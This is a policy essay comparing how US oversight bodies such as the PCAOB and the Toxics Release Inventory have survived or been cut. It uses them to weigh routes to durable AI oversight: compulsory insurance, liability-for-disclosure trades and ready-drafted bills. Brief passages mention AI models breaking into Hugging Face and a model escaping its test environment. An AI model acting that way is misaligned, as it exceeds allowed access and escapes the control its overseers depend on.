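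The administration could shrink the office without a vote. The Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027* shows the equivalent of 189 full-time staff in 2025 and 72 in 2026. Spending falls from $100.5 million in 2025 to a planned $62.0 million in 2027. The office will keep its data and research centers because the statute requires them, but the data center's staff falls from 29 to 10.

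The levy on large financial firms did not prevent the cuts, because the Treasury decides how much the office may spend. The cuts reduce the levy from $94.2 million in 2025 to $52.0 million in 2027. Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026) points out that they do not reduce the federal deficit. A firm that paid a tenth of the levy would save about $4 million a year, which is small for a large bank. The sponsors of the cuts argued instead that the office duplicates other agencies' research.

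The office has defenders who value its data, but few of them would lose money without it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York relies partly on the data to calculate a benchmark interest rate that has replaced the discredited LIBOR. The office recently began collecting figures on more than $5 trillion of short-term lending that regulators could not see before. More than 50 former officials and academics, including two former chairs of the Federal Reserve, wrote to Congress in its defence in June 2025. In January 2026 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill to guarantee the office a minimum budget and staff, but congress.wiki's *Enhancing Financial Stability Research and Oversight Act* (2026) records no progress since.

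### The accounting oversight board

The same 2025 bill would have abolished the PCAOB, the board that inspects company auditors, moved its work to the SEC within a year, and ended the fees that pay for most of that work. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). Flook (2025) reported in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate* that the SEC had set aside at most $100 million to take over, a quarter of the board's budget. On 19 June the parliamentarian ruled that the provision abolishing the board, too, needed 60 votes.

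The board's funding may have helped protect it from abolition. The *Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB* (2025) emphasized that the board's fees are not public money by law. This legal status made abolition harder to present as a budget measure. The accounting firms agreed that audits needed strong oversight but took no official position on abolishing the board, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Audit Watchdog Created After Enron Might Be Dismantled*.

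The SEC, which appoints the board's members and approves its budget, then replaced all but one member. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). EY is one of the largest firms the board inspects. The board planned to cut its staff from 864 to 817 during 2026 (PCAOB, *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*). In November it approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs SEC approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That is about 12% less than the 2025 budget.

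A change to the rules may matter more than the money. In 2024 the board ordered firms with more than 100 public-company clients to have at least one independent person review how they judged their own quality controls. Audit firms and the US Chamber of Commerce objected, and some firms reported trouble finding qualified people. George Botic, the only member left from that board, wanted the current board to consider keeping the requirement for firms with more than 500 clients. Only five firms would have had to comply, but they audit companies that make up about 98% of the US stock market by value (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB Proposes Rollbacks to Quality Control Standard Amid Audit Firm Pushback*). The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the firms, supported dropping the requirement entirely. The PCAOB (2026) voted to do that in September, subject to the SEC's approval.

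This looks a lot like smothering, but the board is doing more than winding down. In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it created five specialist units to investigate misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). It still inspects auditors, with less money and without an outside check that the firms disliked.

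### The Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory, the public record of factories' toxic releases, was weakened in 2006 and later restored. That December, the Environmental Protection Agency let more factories file a short form, which names a chemical but gives no quantities. Previously, a factory could use the form if it released or otherwise handled no more than 500 pounds of the chemical as waste in a year. The new limit for most chemicals was 5,000 pounds, of which the factory could release up to 2,000.

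The Government Accountability Office estimated that more than 3,500 factories could stop reporting any quantities. Each would save less than $900 a year on average. Those savings were too small to explain a hard-fought campaign, but the regulator could loosen the rule without one.

The inventory's users fought the change. Environmental groups opposed it, and twelve states sued to overturn it. In March 2009, after Democrats had won the presidency and larger majorities, Congress restored the old reporting rules in a large spending law. The change in government helped, but by then the users had kept up their opposition for more than two years. Congress later extended the inventory with a 2019 law that added more than 150 of the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS and provided for others to join the list automatically.

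### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board had even less protection. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022, under an executive order, to investigate major cyberattacks as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. Its members came from government and the security industry. No statute established the board, and it had no power to demand documents. In 2023 the department asked Congress for a statute and for that power, but Congress did not act.

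The board's best-known report, published in 2024, examined how Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft-hosted email accounts, including those of senior US officials. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and needed to overhaul its security culture. So the board could do useful work when a company cooperated voluntarily.

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. One memo covered every committee, so nobody had to argue that the board was useless. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation against American telephone companies, and never finished. As of July 2026, the government had not revived the board.

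The National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, has lasted for nearly sixty years. Congress created it by statute and gave it subpoena power, but the statute may not fully explain its survival. Airlines, aircraft makers and the families of crash victims want to know why planes crash, and they would object immediately if the government closed the board.

### A sharing law with many friends and an expiry date

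The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the hardest case for Patashnik's theory, because organized businesses want it and it has lapsed anyway. The act lets companies share information about cyberattacks with each other and with the government, and protects them from lawsuits when they follow its rules. Congress gave it a ten-year life. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) records what followed:

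- The act expired on 30 September 2025, during a government shutdown.
- Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026.
- It lapsed again for several days, and Congress then extended it to the end of September.

Another stopgap now keeps the law on sharing cyber threat information in force until 11 December 2026. A coalition of 35 industry groups is pressing for a longer extension, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*. Business groups want a ten-year extension and hope to secure it in the annual defence bill, Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*.

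The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the responsible committee. He will accept a long renewal only if it includes a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Because the law expires, he only has to withhold his agreement, rather than find the votes to repeal a popular law. Businesses have been strong enough to get the law revived each time, but not to stop a chairman from using the deadline to seek something else.

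The first lapse did little harm to information sharing between companies. Weiss, of Health-ISAC, through which health-care organizations warn one another of attacks, saw almost no change among its members, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*. But organizations became less willing to share information with the federal government.

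### When beneficiaries defend a measure

Orphan-drug incentives, in which drug makers and patient groups had a great deal at stake, have done far better. In 2017 the House voted to abolish the tax credit for trials of rare-disease drugs. The final law instead halved the credit to 25% of costs and kept the seven years without competition. In 2025 Congress exempted more rare-disease drugs from Medicare price negotiations, at a cost of several billion dollars over ten years. The exemption was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which House Republicans had also tried to use against the two financial watchdogs.

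This protection has a drawback, because the companies that the incentives had created could defend them even where they no longer served their purpose. In 1990 Congress passed a bill that would, among other changes, have ended a drug's exclusive rights once the number of patients grew too large. Biotechnology companies lobbied against it, and President George H. W. Bush refused to sign it.

Compulsory audits show the same pattern over a longer period. The requirement has lasted more than ninety years, and a large profession depends on the work. That profession defends the requirement to buy audits much more reliably than it defends rules meant to ensure they are done well. It opposed the oversight board and later the outside quality check.

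A measure's beneficiaries may also protect it without helping it expand. Patashnik and Zelizer call Medicare a tremendous political success, but it did not lead to similar coverage for other groups, although some of its sponsors had hoped it would.

### What protects a body

| Body or measure | Own statute? | Where the money comes from | Who would miss it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
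| Office of Financial Research | Yes | A levy, within a budget the Treasury sets | Regulators and researchers | Open, with a much smaller staff |
| Accounting oversight board | Yes | Fees, within a budget the SEC approves | Investors | Open, with less money and a weaker rule |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Yes | Factories pay to report; Congress funds the agency | Residents, states and environmental groups | Restored in 2009 and since extended |
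| Cyber Safety Review Board | No | The department's budget | Security specialists | Gone |
| 2015 sharing law | Yes, with an expiry date | It needs little | Many industries | Due to expire on 11 December |
| Orphan-drug incentives | Yes | Tax credits and higher prices | Drug makers and patients | Smaller tax credit, wider price exemption |
| Compulsory audits | Yes | Companies pay their auditors | The accounting profession | In force |

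A statute mainly protects a body from abolition. The one body that no longer exists was the only one without a statute, and in 2025 the need for 60 Senate votes saved two others. But a statute does not decide how many people an office employs or how keen its director is. Money from outside annual appropriations helps only if the office's opponents don't control the amount. In both cases with such funding, the executive branch or its appointees could still cut the budget.

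A measure's most dependable defenders are people who would lose income without it. People who use its data come next, if there are enough of them and they already care about the subject. The inventory's users had an environmental movement behind them, while the Office of Financial Research had the support of eminent economists who could write letters. Seven cases are not enough to separate these influences properly, because a measure with rich beneficiaries is also more likely to get a good statute.

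### How well protected are the AI measures?

Illinois's annual audits most resemble the financial audits of the 1930s. A statute requires them, developers will pay for them, and from 2028 auditors will have income to defend. The FRONTIER Act's audits would have the same advantages. If AI auditors behave like accountants, they will defend the requirement and resist close supervision of their own work. California's voluntary scheme gives auditors much less to defend, because a developer can stop buying assessments at any time.

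The office that would run the FRONTIER Act's system is much weaker. It would be established by statute, but the July text appropriated no money for it and set up no levy. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint its head, the Under Secretary for AI Security, without Senate confirmation or a fixed term. A fixed term might not have helped much, since the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026. A Secretary who disliked the office could leave it with a handful of staff and an indifferent leader without needing Congress to repeal anything.

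The bill's open-ended preemption of state law is far more durable, because nothing in the July text makes it depend on whether the federal system works. States still could not replace the federal office's audits or incident reports with their own if the office shrank, as the Office of Financial Research has, or if a court struck down the federal duties but left the preemption standing. Developers would therefore keep the preemption they want by default, even though the federal oversight that safety groups want would need fresh support every year.

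CAISI, the federal office that now tests AI models, was created by executive decision, as the Cyber Safety Review Board was. It began in 2023, and the next administration renamed it and changed its mission in 2025. It has at least one advantage over the board, which is that developers find its tests useful and some want the office to grow.

A different weakness of incident reports is that the state laws and the FRONTIER Act keep them confidential. If an agency stopped analysing developers' reports, or accepted less informative ones, few outsiders could tell. The Toxics Release Inventory, by contrast, acquired defenders because anyone could look up a nearby factory's toxic releases. California's anonymous summaries, which begin in 2027, may give researchers and journalists information they would object to losing.

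The Workforce Transparency Act would make figures on AI use public, so economists and officials might come to rely on them. But developers would supply the data voluntarily, and any of them could stop if the figures became inconvenient.

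## What could give the remaining AI measures a backer?

Three AI measures still have no organized backer: verification by someone the developer neither picks nor pays, compulsory usage data, and the publication of incident reports. Compulsory insurance looks like the best way to win support for independent verification. Child-protection groups could campaign for usage data, and developers might accept publication in return for limited protection from lawsuits. These are judgements, because nobody has yet fully tried any of these approaches for AI.

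### Compulsory insurance

An insurer that pays for AI accidents gains when there are fewer of them. If developers had to buy liability insurance, their insurers would want to know how much people use each model, what has gone wrong and whether the safeguards work. The Institute for Law & AI uses house fires to show why an insurer may care more about safety than its customers do. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, but its owner has little reason to pay for their safety. A company that insures the whole street has more reason to, because it combines many small stakes, in Olson's terms, into one large one.

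Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when this reduces harm. Insurance can also increase harm, because a company with less to lose may take less care. Trout expects insurers to outweigh this effect under certain conditions:

- The policies are large and the customers few. Industry insiders said that policies above about $100 million get far more attention.
- The insurer specializes in the field. The best kind is a mutual, which its customers own.
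- One insurer has most of the market, so rivals cannot profit from its safety research.
- The law makes liability strict and clear. Otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to help customers avoid blame than to prevent accidents.

Trout's examples fit these conditions fairly well. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on what it finds. Insurance against rare disasters such as oil spills seems to have reduced harm, but insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes increased it. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have mostly taught them how to avoid lawsuits. Trout derived the conditions largely from theory. Trout also works for the insurer AIUC, which did not fund the research.

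Car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road-safety agency did, and they lobbied to make airbags compulsory. They probably needed a law because they insured drivers and had no contract with the carmakers. The insurer of a hospital that uses a chatbot likewise has no contract with the chatbot's developer, so it might campaign for public usage data. A developer's own insurer could demand the figures and keep them private.

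Trout nevertheless wants the mandate to cover a few frontier developers. Each would need about $2 billion or more of insurance against specified catastrophes, and could not buy it from a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Insurers might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the amount insured, which is $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. Trout expects the market to fail above roughly $500 million. The government would then encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to force insurance companies into a joint pool if the developers did not.

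This plan would do more for verification than for public data. An insurer with $2 billion at stake wants an honest examiner and can choose one itself, which is why AI Frontiers prefers insurance to verifiers that developers hire. AIUC already requires customers to pass an audit against its own standard and undergo outside evaluations every quarter, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). A mutual insurer would be less independent because the developers would jointly own it.

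The best reason to doubt insurers is their record in cyber insurance. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who make the sceptics' case in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, made shallow checks and often reimbursed ransoms. CSIS replies that those insurers lacked shared incident data and a way to verify their customers' security, and that governments should supply both for AI. (Fathom, which promotes independent verification organizations, paid for the study.) That is sensible policy, but it makes the route circular, because insurers were supposed to provide the political support for incident data and now need that data before they can play their part.

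Catastrophes are harder still. Trout finds that insurers have done reasonably well at pricing dangers they knew about, including nuclear accidents and the effect of pandemics on life insurance. The attacks of September 11 and the business closures of Covid-19 surprised them, but also surprised governments and markets. A $2 billion policy would also cover only 2% of a $100 billion disaster. Trout argues that beyond a certain size, larger losses would not make anyone much more careful, but gives no data.

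Other proposals would have someone besides ordinary insurers cover the largest losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn regular payments from a developer but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Trout (2024) would make government the insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee for each large training run.

### Insurers are backing away from AI

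By April 2026 state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. More than 60 insurance groups filed for exclusions that year. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard forms that many of them used. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because of an accusation alone.

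*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counted 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force by August. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reported that the head of the insurance broker Marsh warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if exclusions are too broad.

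Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* describes insurers as possible allies. However, an insurer that excludes AI from its policies no longer loses money on AI accidents, so it has little reason to campaign for data about them. Not all insurers are excluding AI. AIG obtained permission to do so but said it had no plans to use it, and specialist insurers sell AI policies of up to $50 million. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it.

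### Trading lawsuits for disclosure

Developers that fear lawsuits have a reason to support a disclosure law if it also protects them from some of those lawsuits. This bargain gives the measure a commercial backer immediately, but some people whom AI later injures may be unable to sue.

| Proposal | What the developer does | What it gets | What an injured person loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publishes safety and transparency reports | A shield against lawsuits over mass disasters | Claims based on ordinary carelessness |
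| Ohio HB 628 | Passes a check by a licensed verifier | A strong presumption that it is not liable | Most claims without proof of deliberate misconduct or concealment |
| Connecticut's pilot | Passes a voluntary check | A certificate that counts as evidence | Some advantage in court, but not the right to sue |
| H.R. 9477 | Reports incidents to the government | A ban on using its reports in lawsuits | Use of the report, but not the right to sue |

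The Illinois bill offers developers the most protection for the least in return. It would shield them from liability for disasters that cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, and for the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported it. A developer would keep its protection unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). According to the summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer could comply by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements. A developer that had already agreed to those requirements might therefore gain protection without making a new commitment.

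Protecting only the incident report costs victims much less than giving the developer full immunity. Suppose 1,000 people each suffer $1 million of harm and each has a 20% chance of winning in court. Full immunity would cost them $200 million in expected compensation. Barring the developer's report as evidence would cost them almost nothing if the developer would not otherwise have written it. The law would have to keep ordinary company records available, or developers could hide evidence by putting it in a report.

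Legislators could give this protection in return for publication. H.R. 9477 gives it but keeps the reports confidential, so other developers cannot learn from them. Aviation has a more useful arrangement. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports of near misses, removed the names and given the people who file them limited protection from penalties. Pilots and air traffic controllers send tens of thousands a year. Trout and colleagues want NIST to run a voluntary version for AI.

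Anonymity would work less well for AI than for aviation, since there are many thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers. Readers might immediately recognize the company from an account of a model escaping its test environment. Publishing after a delay would help a little, but most of the protection would have to come from the ban on using reports in court.

The more developers fear being sued, the more they would offer in exchange for legal protection. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that an injured person must now show that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm, which is difficult in a new field. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would instead make frontier developers liable for any catastrophic harm their models cause, even if nobody could prove a defect. If states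 passed such laws, developers would have more reason to agree to disclosure in return for protection from liability.

The most serious objection to these bargains is that future victims cannot negotiate. Legislators can still defend them, as California's did by removing the liability protection from SB 813. But a trade that protects reports and leaves developers responsible for their conduct is much easier to justify than one that removes the right to sue.

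### Borrowing a cause that already has support

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone advises advocates to propose measures that reduce AI risks and also serve goals politicians already have. Whittlestone warns that the second benefit must be real, not a pretext for safety policy, and suggests crisis preparedness and government monitoring of AI capabilities as measures that serve both purposes.

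Child-protection groups could have reason to support the reporting of usage data. California will require companion chatbots to report how often they refer users to crisis services, but not how many conversations concern self-harm. A company that reports 2,000 referrals might have referred 2% of 100,000 such conversations, or only 0.5% of 400,000. A parents' group has an obvious use for the missing figure, and California could obtain it by adding one line to the report. Bills that let families sue would make it more useful. *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* describes a Michigan bill under which children and their guardians could seek damages for harm from certain chatbots.

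Such a law would establish that a government can require usage figures, even though the figures would not show how often businesses rely on AI for medical or financial decisions. At first, that precedent may matter more than how much the figures cover.

Incident reporting fits more naturally with national security, and McGregor advises governments to start there. But many AI failures involve no attacker. Tech Policy Press reported that Wolf River Electric, a solar-panel installer, sued Google for $110 million, saying it had lost $24 million in sales because of false search results. A database limited to security would omit that case, as well as chatbots that encourage self-harm and software that invents medical codes.

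It would also leave out some of the safest reports to publish. CSIS points out that news of an invented medical code doesn't help attackers the way news of an unfixed security hole does. A security programme may therefore involve more secrecy than most AI incidents need.

Nobody has measured well how much a security-only database would miss. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports a claim by Erin Kenneally, who founded a company that provides evidence to insurers, that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Some of those may still have been security incidents, because standard controls can also fail against a real attack.

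Starting with security is still reasonable if the law sets a date for extending reporting to other harms. Leaving the extension to an agency's discretion would be risky. Congress left the assignment of credit ratings to the SEC, which never acted.

### A bill kept ready for a disaster

A disaster can make legislators act before opponents can weaken a proposal. Whittlestone suggests preparing regulations that have no chance of being adopted today so that they are ready when interest returns. This requires a complete draft, a legislator willing to introduce it, and an event that the draft plausibly addresses.

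The summer of 2026 was a partial test. The FRONTIER Act's text is dated 22 July, one day after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill turned one part of its sponsors' June draft into legislation, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* noted, so they could move quickly. Yet they were still rewriting the bill in November. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, by contrast, became law 35 days after WorldCom's announcement.

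The July hack injured nobody, and the bill was also tied to the dispute over preemption. The events of the summer therefore suggest that a frightening near miss cannot get a bill passed if potential supporters dislike it for another reason. They do not show what would happen after a disaster with many victims, or with a bill that contained only incident reporting.

Some bills are already drafted. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), which leaves a blank for the state's name, would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A similar bill on verification would have to settle who assigns the verifier, how much the developer pays into a common fund and what happens if no qualified verifier is available, and these questions are much easier to answer before a disaster.

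Keeping a bill ready for a disaster can be worthwhile even if the bill will probably never pass. Suppose the work costs $500,000 a year, a suitable disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year, and having a bill ready raises the chance of a law afterwards from 10% to 30%. The work then adds one percentage point to the chance of a law each year (5% × 20 percentage points), which for a measure worth $2 billion is an expected gain of $20 million a year. But a firm that would receive 0.2% of the benefit can expect to gain only $40,000 a year, less than the work costs, so someone else has to pay for it.

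Laws passed in a panic can be bad. The drafters of the 1933 securities law worked for only a few days and left open who would hire the auditor. Opponents can also keep a bill ready, perhaps one that combines weak oversight with broad preemption. Early drafting reduces the danger because experts can criticize a bill while nobody is in a hurry. A compulsory review after a few years would also help, provided the law stays in force in the meantime. An expiry date would instead let one hostile committee chairman block its renewal to extract concessions, as happened with the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats.

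### Paying for a champion

Donors can fund a campaign when the beneficiaries will not. The best evidence that this works is Fathom, a philanthropically funded group that sponsored California's SB 813. According to CSIS, the senator behind Connecticut's pilot built it directly on Fathom's framework. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea, and Ohio's legislature has a bill. Fathom took about two years to get a proposal with little natural support into state law.

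The money went to a campaign for Fathom's version of verification, in which developers choose among competing verifiers. Anyone who wants a regulator to assign verifiers instead would need a different donor, one willing to disagree with both the developers and the existing campaign. Green-Lowe's argument that AI policy has too few advocates is therefore only partly right. More advocates would help, but what they ask for depends on who pays them.

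Public money can also support a champion, as it did when Senate staff worked on the 1962 drug law. In a smaller, modern example, the University of Connecticut must evaluate the pilot, which begins in July 2027, and recommend whether to make it permanent. The university will therefore have to raise the question again even if the original campaigners have gone.

Support that depends on a donor can disappear when the donor's interests change. This matters less if the campaign has created auditors whose income depends on the law, or users who would protest if the published data disappeared. Donors who want a lasting result should therefore fund support for the measure during the first few years after a law passes, when those users are still learning that the data exist.

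A few rich donors may also have too much influence, especially if their money comes from AI companies. Disclosing funding only partly solves this, because readers can discount a sponsored study but cannot see the proposals that nobody sponsored. Funding from several sources with different interests would be better.

The ratings below are judgements about how well each route suits each measure.

| Route | Verification the developer neither picks nor pays for | Compulsory usage data | Published incident reports |
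|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | **Best fit.** Missing: a mandate that bars captives, and enough insurers willing to sell cover | Good. Missing: insurers that cover AI users instead of excluding them | Fair. Missing: a reason for insurers to want the reports public |
| Liability trade | Weak. Missing: verifiers reliable enough to justify limiting lawsuits | Weak. Missing: a protection that developers want in return | **Best fit.** Missing: a group that insists on publication |
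| Another cause | Fair, through child protection. Missing: a link to frontier models | **Best fit**, through child protection. Missing: a group that makes the figures a top demand | Fair, through security. Missing: a fixed date for covering other harms |
| Bill kept ready | Good. Missing: a finished text on who assigns verifiers | Weak. Missing: a disaster that makes people ask about usage | Good. Missing: a bill free of the preemption dispute |
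| Paid champion | Good. Missing: a donor who opposes letting developers choose | Fair. Missing: money to build up users of the data | Fair. Missing: a campaign with publication as its main aim |
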